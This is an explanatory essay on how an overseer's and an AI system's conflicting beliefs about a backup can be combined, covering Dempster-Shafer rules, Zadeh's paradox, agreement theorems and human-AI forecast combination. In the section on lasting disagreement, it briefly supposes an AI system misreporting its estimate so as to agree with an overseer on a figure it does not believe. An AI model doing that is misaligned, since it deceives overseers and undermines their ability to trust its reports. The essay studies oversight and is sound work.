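Zadeh set out his criticism in a memorandum at the University of California, Berkeley, and returned to it in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. In the version Dezert and Smarandache retell, two doctors examine the same patient. One gives 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to a tumor, and the other gives 0.9 to concussion and 0.1 to a tumor. Combining these with Dempster's rule gives certainty that the patient has a tumor. Other versions use 0.99 and 0.01. The backup example uses the doctors' numbers with the states renamed.

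Zadeh objected to the division by 1 − K, which researchers call normalization. His 1984 review compares it to polling experts about a submarine and ignoring those who think there is no submarine in the area. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013), a paper from the mid-1980s that went online much later, Zadeh and Ralescu proposed a test for whether two sources may be combined at all. The test builds on the database view of the theory from Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). In this view, each source is a column in a table, each row is an individual, and each entry is a set of possible values. The sources can be combined only if someone could fill in the table so that the two entries in every row overlap.

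If the rows are 100 nights, the overseer's column must contain "intact" in 90 of them. The AI system's column never contains it, so at least 90 rows contain a contradiction and the beliefs fail the test. But the test is extremely strict. In Zadeh and Ralescu's own example of a failure, one source gives two states probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the other gives them 1/3 and 2/3. Any two probability distributions fail unless they are identical, because a single state overlaps only with itself, so an overseer who gives a state 0.90 and an AI system that gives it 0.89 could not combine their beliefs.

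Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, replied with a different table, in which the masses are conditional distributions. With such masses, Zadeh's test does not restrict Dempster's rule. Yen's table seems closer to the backup case, where the overseer and the AI system judge a single night from different evidence rather than keeping rival records of the same hundred nights.

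*Normalization and the Representation of Nonmonotonic Knowledge in the Theory of Evidence* (2013) shows that combining sources that don't conflict can only sharpen what each already supported, but that normalization removes this guarantee when they do conflict. In the backup example, the plausibility of "incomplete" is 0.1 for each party alone and 1 after their beliefs are combined.

### The same beliefs under other rules

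Zadeh's criticism led other researchers to propose many alternative rules. In *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*, Florea, Dezert and colleagues applied several of them to the numbers from the backup example. The table includes their results for four of them and adds Smets's rule, Murphy's averaging and two ways of pooling ordinary probabilities.

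| Rule | Result for the backup | What it assumes about the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Incomplete 1 | Both are reliable and independent, and the frame is complete |
| Smets | Empty set 0.99, incomplete 0.01 | Both are reliable and independent, but the frame may lack the true state |
| Yager | Whole frame 0.99, incomplete 0.01 | Where they conflict, neither report can be relied on |
| Dubois and Prade | Intact or lost 0.81, intact or incomplete 0.09, incomplete or lost 0.09, incomplete 0.01 | Both are right where they are compatible, and at least one is right where they conflict |
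| PCR5 | Intact 0.486, lost 0.486, incomplete 0.028 | They are independent, and each deserves a share of the conflict in proportion to the mass it staked |
| Murphy's averaging | Intact 0.488, lost 0.488, incomplete 0.024 | They are equally reliable, and their average can stand in for each of them |
| Linear pooling, equal weights | Intact 0.45, lost 0.45, incomplete 0.10 | Either belief could be the right one to adopt, with equal chances |
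| Logarithmic pooling, equal weights | Incomplete 1 | Each can veto a state, and agreement between them is not extra evidence |

PCR5 is the fifth of a family of "proportional conflict redistribution" rules from Dezert and Smarandache. It returns each conflicting product to the two states that produced it, in proportion to their masses. Intact and lost had equal masses, so each gets half of their 0.81, or 0.405. The 0.09 from intact (0.9) and incomplete (0.1) splits nine to one, which gives intact 0.081. The 0.09 from lost and incomplete splits the same way. Intact therefore ends with 0.405 + 0.081 = 0.486.

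Murphy's rule has two versions. In *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule*, Smarandache and Dezert describe it as a plain average, which for the backup is the same as linear pooling. The version in the table then combines that average with itself by Dempster's rule. This squares 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 and rescales the results, so the two states at 0.45 gain a little.

Linear pooling averages the probabilities, and logarithmic pooling multiplies them after raising each to a power:

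linear: P(s) = w × P₁(s) + (1 − w) × P₂(s)

logarithmic: P(s) ∝ P₁(s)^w × P₂(s)^(1 − w)

The weight w sets how much the first party's beliefs count. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the two parties' terms, so a zero probability from either party rules out a state. It therefore returns the same certainty as Dempster's rule.

Some of these rules differ less than they appear to once someone has to act. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* by Martin, Osswald and colleagues (2009) gives the formula for the betting probabilities that Smets proposed for decisions, which excludes the mass on the empty set and rescales the rest. For the backup, the formula divides 0.01 by 0.01, so Smets's rule also makes it certain that the backup is incomplete. Its advantage is that a person can see the 0.99 first and decide not to bet. With Dubois and Prade's rule, the betting probabilities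 are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the same as the linear pool. The two match for any two probability distributions, because Dubois and Prade's rule splits each conflicting product evenly between the two states involved. Yager's rule gives about one third for each state, so it discards nearly everything that either party knew.

Lefevre, Colot and Vannoorenberghe (2002), in *Reply to the Comments of R. Haenni*, put many of these rules into one formula:

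m(A) = (products whose overlap is A) + w(A) × K

The weights w(A) add up to 1 and determine where the conflicting mass goes. Any choice of weights yields a rule, so there are infinitely many rules. Lefevre and colleagues report that tuning the weights increased the share of correct answers in a pattern-recognition task. Tuning requires a set of cases with known answers, which someone merging sensor data may well have, but an overseer who has disagreed with an AI system about a handful of backups does not.

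The alternatives also have drawbacks. Dempster's rule gives the same result whatever order the reports arrive in, but PCR5 doesn't if it combines them one at a time. With the same three reports, PCR5 gives 0.82 to intact if the test restore comes last and 0.55 if the AI system's belief comes last. Combining all three at once avoids this, but it requires keeping every report and redoing the calculation whenever a new one arrives.

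Averaging also gives too much weight to an uninformed opinion. Suppose the overseer has never looked at the backup and assigns one third to each state. Linear pooling lowers the AI system's belief that the backup is lost from 0.9 to 0.62, whereas Dempster's rule leaves it at 0.9, which is sensible because the overseer has added no information.

### The link with Bayes' rule

The strange result isn't peculiar to evidence theory. Suppose that the overseer and the AI system start from the same prior probability for each state and then look at separate evidence. If their evidence is conditionally independent, Bayes' rule gives

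P(s | both bodies of evidence) ∝ P₁(s) × P₂(s) / P(s)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the two parties' probabilities after seeing their own evidence, and P(s) is the prior. With a uniform prior, dividing by P(s) makes no difference, so the formula reduces to the product of the two probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. This is Dempster's rule for masses on single states. In this example, two of the three products are zero whatever the prior is. Anyone who rejects the resulting certainty about "incomplete" must therefore reject the beliefs, the independence assumption or Bayes' rule.

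Once small probabilities replace the zeros, the combined result depends on the prior. Suppose the overseer gives 0.89 to intact, 0.10 to incomplete and 0.01 to lost, and the AI system gives 0.01, 0.10 and 0.89. With a uniform prior, the combined probabilities are 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32. If instead 90% of backups are intact, 5% are incomplete and 5% are lost, and both parties have already taken this into account, Bayes' rule gives 0.03 to intact, 0.52 to incomplete and 0.46 to lost. The overseer's 0.89 was slightly below the base rate of 0.90, so the overseer had found no evidence that this backup was intact, while the AI system had found strong evidence that it was not.

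Dempster's rule does not remove a shared base rate, so it counts the base rate twice. This is likely to matter when combining a person's beliefs with a model's, since both usually reflect the fact that most backups succeed.

### Blaming the inputs

Shafer's reply to Zadeh was that the conclusion is correct if the experts are perfectly reliable. Cohen (2013) recounts it in another paper from the 1980s that went online later. The overseer rules out lost, and the AI system rules out intact. If neither can be wrong, only incomplete remains. Real experts can be wrong, so Shafer's remedy is to discount their beliefs before combining them. With a reliability of α, discounting works as follows:

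m′(A) = α × m(A), for every set A except the whole frame

m′(whole frame) = α × m(whole frame) + 1 − α

Discounting the overseer by 10% (α = 0.9) turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.81 and 0.09, with 0.1 on the whole frame.

Rolf Haenni, another defender of the rule, argued in 2005 that Zadeh had modeled the problem badly. His suggestions included letting the patient have more than one disease and discounting both doctors by 20%. R Project's *Zadeh Example* works through a version that ends with about 0.495 for each leading diagnosis and 0.01 for the tumor.

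The table shows the results of trying both kinds of repair on the backup. In the "zeros" rows, each party moves a little probability from the state it considers most likely to the state it had ruled out. Every row uses Dempster's rule.

| Change to the beliefs | Intact | Incomplete | Lost | Whole frame | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Zeros become 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.99 |
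| Zeros become 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Zeros become 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Both discounted by 1% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.97 |
| Overseer discounted by 1%, AI system by 2% | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.005 | 0.96 |
| Both discounted by 10% | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Both discounted by 20% | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

This largely supports Shafer and Haenni's account of where the trouble comes from. Replacing each zero with a doubt of about 1.1%, or applying a discount of about 1.4%, is enough to stop "incomplete" from being the most probable state. A 10% discount gives a result close to what most people would expect, which is that the backup is probably either intact or lost, with both equally likely.

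The table also shows why the repair is hard to use. Changing a zero to 0.01 cuts the combined probability of "incomplete" from 1 to 0.36, yet most people could not deliberately make an adjustment that small. K barely changes, so a reader could not use it to detect the change in the answer.

### Blaming the rule

Dezert and Smarandache reply that Haenni solved a modified problem rather than Zadeh's own. They object that some states, unlike diseases, cannot coexist, such as the possible remainders when a number is divided by 3. The backup states also exclude one another, so letting several be true at once doesn't help here. Dezert and Smarandache also ask why the discount should be 20% and not 15% or 22%. For the backup, this choice hardly matters, since "incomplete" gets between 0.10 and 0.12 at all three values, but the choice between 1% and 10% matters a great deal.

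Their other argument is that sources can conflict without being unreliable. One professor may call a student very good and another very bad, and both can be right if one is judging mathematics and the other English. This is true, but the professors are answering different questions, so their beliefs don't belong in one frame. The example is a reason to check that sources are answering the same question before using any combination rule, including PCR5.

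Florea and colleagues make what seems a better objection. Nobody can estimate a source's reliability on a kind of problem that has never come up before, and some problems never repeat. An overseer and an AI agent have this difficulty when they face an unfamiliar storage failure. Florea and colleagues add that the rule's conditions are often too hard to satisfy in practice.

Florea and colleagues also tested the rules in a simulation where the truth was known. A system had to identify one of 135 military targets from 25 reports about radio and radar emitters, and about three in ten reports were false. Each report put 0.8 on the targets that carry the emitter and 0.2 on the whole frame, so the reports were in effect already discounted. Dempster's rule, PCR5, Dubois and Prade's rule and one of the team's own rules all picked the right target. Florea and colleagues fault Dempster's rule for leaving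 almost no probability for a target that differs from the right one by a single emitter, but it is hard to tell from one simulated run whether that confidence was excessive. The run shows that Dempster's rule can cope with many false reports when the sources leave some mass uncommitted, at least if their errors are independent. The errors were independent in the simulation, but a person and a model may make the same ones.

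### Why a conflict threshold does not help

A natural compromise is to use Dempster's rule when K is low and something else when it is high. Dezert and his co-authors object that no fixed threshold separates good results from bad ones. Their counterexample, which Aragão and Alcântara (2024) restate in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem*, again has two doctors. Translated to the backup, it looks like this:

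| Set of states | Overseer | AI system | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Intact or incomplete | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Lost | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Whole frame | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The combined belief is the same as the overseer's, so the AI system's warning has had no effect, although the system has evidence and nobody has called it unreliable. K is 0.8 here. If the AI system instead puts only 0.05 on lost, 0.5 on "intact or incomplete" and 0.45 on the whole frame, K falls to 0.05 and the combined belief is still the overseer's. A threshold on K between 0.05 and 0.8 would reject the first calculation and accept the second, although both have the same flaw. Albena Tchamova and Dezert call this the rule's "dictatorial power" in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, and they prefer PCR5.

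Shafer's side also replies that the overseer, by putting no mass on any set that contains "lost", has declared a lost backup impossible. The AI system's evidence only helps to decide between "lost" and everything else, a question the overseer considers settled. Discounting the overseer by 1% raises the combined belief in "lost" from 0 to 0.04, which is enough to stop the company from deleting the originals. A 10% discount raises it to 0.29.

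The counterexample therefore shows that the threshold on K is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong. An overseer should look for states that one party has ruled out entirely, since these cause false certainty at any level of K. In the earlier table, too, replacing the zeros with 0.01 removes the false certainty, but K stays at 0.97, so a threshold of 0.9 would still reject the calculation.

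### Conflict as a reason to reopen assumptions

Cohen accepts that discounting fixes the example but doubts that anyone can choose the discounts well enough. In Cohen's version, two analysts try to identify an object at a given location, one from photographs and the other from reports by human sources. Each gives 0.99 to a different favorite state and 0.01 to the same third state. Discounting one analyst by 1% and the other by 2% gives their favorite states combined masses of 0.66 and 0.33 respectively, so a one-point difference in assumed reliability makes one answer twice as likely as the other. With discounts of 29% and 30%, which also differ by one point, the masses are about 0.42 and 0.40.

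This is because a party's favorite state keeps support only to the extent that the other party may be unreliable. When the discounts are small, the odds between the two states therefore roughly equal the ratio of the discounts. For the backup, discounting the overseer by 1% and the AI system by 2% gives odds of about two to one for intact over lost. Distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% one takes roughly two thousand checked cases for each party.

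Cohen's deeper complaint is that Shafer's method requires people to judge a source's reliability as if they had not yet heard what it says. A sharp disagreement between two supposedly excellent analysts is a sign that someone overrated at least one of them. The complaint is slightly unfair, since combining discounted beliefs does lower the trust in both sources for the case at hand, as it did with Betty and Sally. But the method has no step for carrying that lower trust over to the next backup, or for finding out why the sources disagreed.

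Cohen designed a system, the Non-Monotonic Probabilist, that takes this further step. It keeps a list of the assumptions behind each belief, such as that the training photographs resemble the new image or that two sources are independent. When conflict is large enough, it first revises an assumption that strongly influences the result but has little evidence behind it. Cohen measures conflict over a statement by taking the belief in it and the belief in its negation, and doubling the smaller of the two. After a 10% discount, the combined belief in "intact" is 0.41 and the belief in its negation is 0.54, so the conflict is 0.82. Without any discount the measure is zero, because Dempster's rule has already removed the contradiction, so the system can react only if its users have allowed for some doubt beforehand.

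Cohen described this as a design and was still exploring its use on aerial photographs, so there is no evidence that it works with a person and an AI system. The general idea is still easy to apply to them. For the backup, the assumptions would include that both parties looked at the same night's backup, that the dashboard was current, and that the AI system read the right disk. Each is quick to check, and checking them is more useful than choosing between PCR5 and an average.

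### When both parties are overconfident

Overconfident people and models produce the near-zero probabilities that cause the trouble. Suppose that when either party gives 0.9 to a state, that state is true only 60% of the time, and each of the other two is true 20% of the time. Replacing both stated beliefs with these figures, multiplying and normalizing gives 0.43 for intact, 0.43 for lost and 0.14 for incomplete, so the earlier certainty about "incomplete" came entirely from the overconfidence.

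Correcting only one party's belief can be worse than correcting neither. A company may well have test results it can use to recalibrate the model, but it seldom has them for the overseer. If the AI system's belief becomes 0.6 for lost and 0.2 for each of the others, and the overseer's stays the same, Dempster's rule gives 0.9 to intact, 0.1 to incomplete and 0 to lost. The overseer's zero now cancels a warning that should have had a weight of 0.6. Logarithmic pooling also gives 0 to lost, whereas linear pooling gives it 0.3.

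Overconfidence does at least as much harm when the two parties agree. If both give 0.9 to lost and 0.1 to incomplete, Dempster's rule and Murphy's averaging both raise lost to 0.99, and PCR5 raises it to 0.97. Linear and logarithmic pooling leave it at 0.9. The corrected figures give a product of only 0.82, and even that assumes the parties' errors are independent. If both parties read the same dashboard, the second report adds no information and the figure should stay at 0.6.

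## Theorems about agreement and about combining two forecasters

A combination rule merges two beliefs as they stand. The overseer and the AI system could instead tell each other how likely they think it is that the backup is lost, revise their estimates and repeat. Several theorems show that ideal reasoners who do this end up agreeing, and limit how long it takes. Other theorems, with mostly negative results, cover cases where each party answers once and a formula combines the answers or picks one.

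### Aumann's theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved the first of these results in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He considers two people who start with the same prior probabilities and then learn different things. A fact is common knowledge between them if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. If their resulting probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

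The proof uses the set of all situations compatible with what is common knowledge. In every one of them, the first person gives the event probability p, whatever else that person has seen, so the event's average probability across the set is p. The same reasoning for the second person gives q. Because the two people share a prior, the two averages are equal, so p = q.

Each party can therefore treat the other's estimate as evidence. If a perfect reasoner with the same prior as the overseer gives "lost" a probability of 0.9, the overseer can infer that the reasoner has seen something alarming, even without knowing what it was. Two such reasoners with the beliefs in the backup example would settle on "incomplete", which is also the result of Dempster's rule.

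### One exchange of estimates

In 1982, the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis studied how two parties reach agreement. The parties take turns announcing their current estimates, and each revises after hearing the other. If the number of possible situations is finite, they must eventually reach the same estimate, because each announcement can only rule situations out, and at some point no more can be ruled out.

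Suppose that there are eight equally common kinds of night, and the backup is lost on kinds 4 and 5. The overseer's log separates kinds 1–4 from kinds 5–8. The AI system's disk diagnostics separate kinds 1–5 from kinds 6–8. Both parties know all this. Tonight is kind 1, so the backup is fine, but neither party can tell. They exchange their estimates of the chance of loss:

| Message | What the other party can infer |
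|---|---|
| Overseer: 1/4 | Nothing, because the overseer would also give 1/4 on kinds 5–8 |
| AI system: 2/5 | Tonight is not kind 6, 7 or 8, when the AI system would have given 0 |
| Overseer: 1/4 | The log shows kinds 1–4. Otherwise only kind 5 would remain, and the overseer would now be certain of a loss |
| AI system: 1/4 | Nothing more, and the estimates are equal |

The overseer's second message repeats the first, but this time it lowers the AI system's estimate from 0.4 to 0.25.

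The example depends on each party knowing which possibilities the other's evidence can distinguish. Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* that the messages are useless without this knowledge, because neither party can work out what to infer from the other's number. An overseer rarely knows this about a model in such detail.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the parties have used all their evidence. Suppose that a backup is intact exactly when two check digits match, and that each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The overseer has one digit and the AI system has the other. Each assigns probability 0.5 to the backup being intact, so they agree at once and have no reason to continue, although comparing the digits would settle the question. Aaronson measures success by whether the parties agree, whether or not they are right, so two parties who ignored their evidence and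 both assigned 0.5 would succeed before exchanging any messages.

### How many messages it takes

Aaronson had suspected that the conversation might have to be absurdly long, which would explain why honest and rational people still disagree. He proved that it doesn't. For two parties with a common prior to agree within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to exchange on the order of

1 / (δε²)

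messages. The number doesn't depend on how much each party knows, and it stays the same if each message is a two-bit summary instead of an exact figure.

The limit exists because useful messages improve accuracy. While the estimates are more than ε apart, hearing the other party's estimate tends to move a party's own, and each such move reduces that party's squared error by about ε² on average. Squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so only about 1/ε² such moves are possible. The factor 1/δ allows for unlucky cases.

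For ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives an upper limit of about 1,000 messages. Two programs can easily exchange that many, but it is far too many for a person. The eight-night example needed only four messages, but Aaronson also constructed cases in which announcing estimates in turn takes almost 1/ε² bits.

He also shows how different these conversations are from real ones. Bob gives a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice gives 90%. If both are ideal reasoners with the same prior, then after announcing her figure, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. Most people would expect Bob to move a few points at most.

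### Calibration in place of perfect reasoning

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace the perfect reasoners with parties who only have to be calibrated in a particular way. In their example, a doctor who can notice how a patient reacts to touch works with a model trained on far more patients than the doctor has seen. Each day, the model and the doctor exchange estimates about a new case until they are within ε of each other, and then both learn the true outcome.

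The condition is called conversation calibration. In the backup example, it requires that the backup be lost on 60% of the nights on which the overseer gave a 0.2 chance of loss and the AI system answered with 0.6. The same must hold for every other pair of figures, in every round, and for the overseer's answers to the AI system. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets the condition automatically, but a party can also meet it without a prior.

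If both parties meet this condition, then over a long enough run they agree within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. This matches Aaronson's limit. Agreement in this setting also comes with better accuracy, although only on average over many days. The final estimates have a lower squared error than either party's first estimates, and the improvement grows with the length of the conversation.

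Agreeing on what to do can be quicker. In another version, the parties announce only the action they think best, so an overseer would only have to answer "delete" or "keep". They stop when each considers the expected benefit of the other's choice to be within ε of the best. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 when ε and δ are both 0.1.

Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to turn any model into one that approximately meets the condition. No comparable method exists for the overseer, so they have to assume the overseer's calibration. Both parties must also learn the outcome after every conversation, which for backups would mean a test restore every night.

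### What a lasting disagreement points to

If an overseer and an AI system still disagree after a long exchange, at least one assumption of these theorems has failed. Either their priors differ, or one of them can't work out what the evidence implies, or the exchange itself has gone wrong.

Economists have mostly blamed disagreement on differences in priors. Aaronson discusses an argument by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson that those differences themselves need explaining. If two people's priors differ because of their upbringing, then they had the same prior before it, and the real difference is in their experience. The argument seems weaker for a person and a model, which have no earlier shared prior. A model trained on server logs from thousands of companies and an overseer who has worked at two may assume different base rates for lost backups, and comparing those rates would be a good first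 step.

Hanson also studied "Bayesian wannabes", agents who can only estimate what a perfect Bayesian would conclude. He found that their disagreements stem from limited computation rather than from different information. An overseer and an AI system with identical logs could disagree for this reason, and giving them more logs wouldn't help.

Communication can fail when the two parties use "intact" in different senses, or when one doubts the other's honesty. The theorems assume that both parties report their real estimates. An AI system that misreported its estimate could agree exactly with an overseer on a figure it didn't believe.

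### The cost of agreement without a common prior

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much harder agreement becomes when people and AI systems start from different priors. N parties must agree on M quantities, each of which depends on a state of the world with up to D possible values. Nayebi has alignment objectives in mind, but the mathematics covers any quantity between 0 and 1, including the chance that a backup is lost. Perfect reasoners can always agree after a number of messages on the order of

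MN²D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

The first term covers building a common prior, and the second covers reaching agreement once that prior exists. For one overseer, one AI system and one question, the total is roughly D + 1/(ε²δ²). With three backup states, D adds little to the total. If the state has to record which of 40 files survived, D is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

Nayebi also proves that some problems need at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, whatever method the parties use. For two parties and one question that is only a few bits, so this bound matters mainly when there are many objectives or many parties. A stronger bound, which grows with D and with the distance between the priors, applies only to methods in which each message can shift the probabilities by a limited factor and the parties build a common prior in one particular way.

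Real people and models must estimate these probabilities by sampling, and the time Nayebi's procedure needs then grows exponentially with D. Even for two parties with a common prior and the very loose targets ε = δ = 0.5, the formula gives a number of steps with more than ten trillion digits. The procedure closely imitates perfect Bayesians, so this figure doesn't show that a useful conversation between a person and a model must take that long.

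The result about rare states is more relevant to an overseer. If two parties have priors that differ only over a very unlikely state, and they learn about each other by sampling, the number of samples they need is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the difference. An overseer and an AI system could therefore agree about thousands of ordinary backups without discovering that they disagree about a rare failure. Nayebi concludes that oversight should concentrate on the cases that matter most for safety instead of covering everything evenly.

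### Multiplying the model's probabilities by a person's error rates

Most of the time there is no long conversation. The model gives probabilities, the person gives a one-word answer, and someone has to combine them. In 2021 Gavin Kerrigan, Padhraic Smyth and Mark Steyvers proposed a way to do this, which Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, analyze in detail. It uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the person gives each answer when each state is the true one:

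P(state | both answers) ∝ (how often the person gives this answer in that state) × (model's probability for the state)

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to intact and 0.3 to lost, and a person who is right 90% of the time in either state says "lost". Multiplying each probability by the chance that the person would say "lost" in that state gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for lost and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for intact. Dividing 0.27 by the total of 0.34 gives lost a probability of 0.79.

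The table matters more than overall accuracy. If the person recognizes 90% of lost backups but also calls about 30% of intact ones "lost", the same answer raises the probability only to 0.56. The person never has to state a probability, which people often do badly. The model and the person can also be tested on different cases. But if 5% of backups are lost, it takes about 2,000 nights to collect the person's judgments on 100 lost ones.

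This method assumes conditional independence, as does the Bayesian product behind Dempster's rule. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that it gives wrong answers even with an ideal model if the person sees only what the model sees. The model's 0.3 then already reflects all the available evidence, so the right answer is still 0.3 after the person speaks, but the formula counts the same evidence twice and gives 0.79.

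### What combination does to calibration

Nalisnick and colleagues treat expertise as the ability to sort cases into groups. A party is calibrated for a grouping if its probability for each case equals the true frequency in that case's group. A party that puts all cases in one group knows only the base rate, while one that uses very fine groups is close to ideal. Nalisnick and colleagues assume that the person and the model are each calibrated for some grouping, and ask how much of that calibration remains when their forecasts are combined.

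The combined forecast can remain calibrated for the model's groups. Outside special cases, it does not remain calibrated for the person's groups, because a single word conveys too little of what the person knows. For example, the person may be right about 98% of familiar disks, which make up three quarters of the total, and 66% of unfamiliar ones, for an average of 90%. When the person says "lost" and the model gives 0.3, the probability of loss should be 0.95 for a familiar disk and 0.45 for an unfamiliar one, but the formula gives 0.79 for both. Training a second model to combine the forecasts doesn't solve this, since it receives the same single word. Asking the person several times would help, and so would a model calibrated for both sets of groups.

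In a simulation of the trained combiner, the average gap between forecast and frequency was 0 within the model's groups. Within the person's groups, the gap was 0.09 when the two parties had overlapping information and 0.14 when they had independent information.

One test of the double-counting problem used 28,997 human judgments of images, made by 145 participants. Researchers adjusted a classifier to make its probabilities better or worse calibrated, then combined each version with a human answer using the confusion matrix. The best-calibrated classifier never gave the best combination. A second test used photographs of skin lesions, with other programs standing in for the human. The best-calibrated classifier gave the best combination when the stand-in saw only the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion. Accuracy was highest with the worst-calibrated classifier when the stand-in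 used the same image as the classifier.

This suggests that an overseer adds most by using information the model can't access. If the overseer only has the same information as the model, adding their opinion may make the combined forecast worse, and this becomes more likely as the model improves.

### Choosing who answers

The alternative to combination is deferral, in which one party answers and that answer stands. If all mistakes count equally, the best rule is to defer to the person when

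P(person is right | x) > the model's highest probability for any state, given x

where x is everything the system can observe about the case. If the person is right on 90% of nights like this one and the model's highest probability is 0.7, the person should answer.

Counting mistakes equally is a poor fit for the backup. If the model gives 0.995 to intact and the person says "lost", the rule uses the model's answer alone, and the company deletes the originals because the 0.5% chance of loss is below its 1% limit. Under the confusion-matrix method, the person's answer would have raised that chance to 4.3%, and the company would have kept the originals.

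Deferral preserves each party's calibration because one of them answers alone. The difficulty then lies in choosing who answers, which is done by a component called the rejector. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the rejector chooses optimally only if it can identify exactly the cases in which the person is more likely to be right. It must therefore distinguish cases more finely when the person's expertise is more fine-grained. At the extreme, the rejector would contain so much of the person's expertise that it could replace the person.

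If the person has information that the system can't observe, the rejector can't do this at all. Suppose the overseer has spoken to the hosting provider on half of all nights, and is right 98% of the time on those nights and 50% of the time on the others. The rejector can't distinguish the two kinds of night, so it uses the average of 74%. If the model is right 80% of the time, the rejector always chooses the model. Choosing the overseer on the nights when they had spoken to the provider would have raised accuracy from 80% to 89%. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore favor combination when the person has a lot of private information. Their results on deferral are mathematical and assume that both parties are calibrated, which is hard to check in practice.

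### No free lunch

Perhaps a simpler rule would do, such as averaging the two probabilities or following whichever party is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no such rule is safe in general. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- There are two possible outcomes, and the goal is to get as many cases right as possible.
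- Two or more parties each give a calibrated probability.
- A fixed rule turns those probabilities into a yes or a no, without randomness and without any other information.
- Nobody knows how the parties' probabilities relate to each other and to the outcome.

They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the *least* accurate party, whatever the situation. Every reliable rule follows the same party in every case, except possibly when another party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (When the chosen party gives exactly 0.5, the rule must always return the same answer.)

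The proof builds situations in which a given rule fails. The following 34 nights, constructed in the same way, defeat averaging:

| Nights | Backup | Overseer's chance of loss | AI system's chance of loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lost | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Lost | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Intact | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Intact | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 12 | Intact | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 12 | Intact | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

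Both parties are perfectly calibrated. For example, the overseer gives 0.6 on five nights, and the backup is lost on three of them. Alone, each party misses three losses and raises two false alarms, which makes five mistakes. The average of their forecasts never reaches 0.5, so averaging misses all six losses. Following the more confident party leads to the same six mistakes.

Calibration fails to help because it describes each party alone. The overseer's 0.2 is correct across all 15 nights on which the overseer gives it, but the backup is lost on all three of those nights when the AI system gives 0.6. A company with records of both parties' estimates and the outcomes could discover this. It could also see that the backup is lost exactly when neither party gives a zero, and a rule based on that would make no mistakes. Peng and colleagues identify independent errors and data on the parties'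 joint behavior as two things that allow other methods to succeed. Conversation calibration supplies some of this joint data, since it requires each estimate to be correct given the other party's last one.

The exception for certainty suggests letting one party decide and allowing the other to overrule it only when certain. If the overseer decides on these 34 nights and the AI system overrules whenever it gives a probability of zero, the number of mistakes falls from five to three. But a probability of 0.95 would not be enough to overrule, and a mistaken zero does as much damage here as in Zadeh's example.

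The result depends on scoring answers as right or wrong. Under squared error, averaging is never worse than the worse party, and on these nights it does better than both, with a total squared error of 2.76 against 3.6 for each party alone. Peng and colleagues leave open the case of more than two outcomes, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the three-state backup.

### Protecting correct human judgments

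A more recent line of work doesn't aim for agreement or a single answer. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, have the person propose a set H of plausible states, which the AI system then edits to produce a final set C. The final set should be as small as possible while meeting two requirements:

P(truth is missing from C | truth is in H) < ε

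P(truth is in C | truth is missing from H) ≥ 1 − δ

The first limits counterfactual harm, in which the AI system removes a correct answer the person already had. The second, complementarity, requires the system to add most of the correct answers the person missed.

They prove that the best final set uses two cutoffs on the probability of each state, one for states the person proposed and another for the rest. Suppose the overseer proposes {intact, incomplete}, and the model assigns 0.25 to intact, 0.05 to incomplete and 0.7 to lost. If the cutoff is 0.1 for proposed states and 0.5 for others, the final set is {intact, lost}. Unlike a combined probability, this set keeps both serious possibilities, so the overseer can see that a test restore should distinguish intact from lost.

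The method sets the cutoffs using past cases with known outcomes, and it requires no assumption about how good the person or the model is. But new cases must resemble the old ones, and the second cutoff uses only cases in which the person left out the true state. With δ = 0.1 and fewer than nine such cases, the method adds every state that the person left out. Another version adjusts the cutoffs after each case, so it can still work when people change their proposals in response to the AI system.

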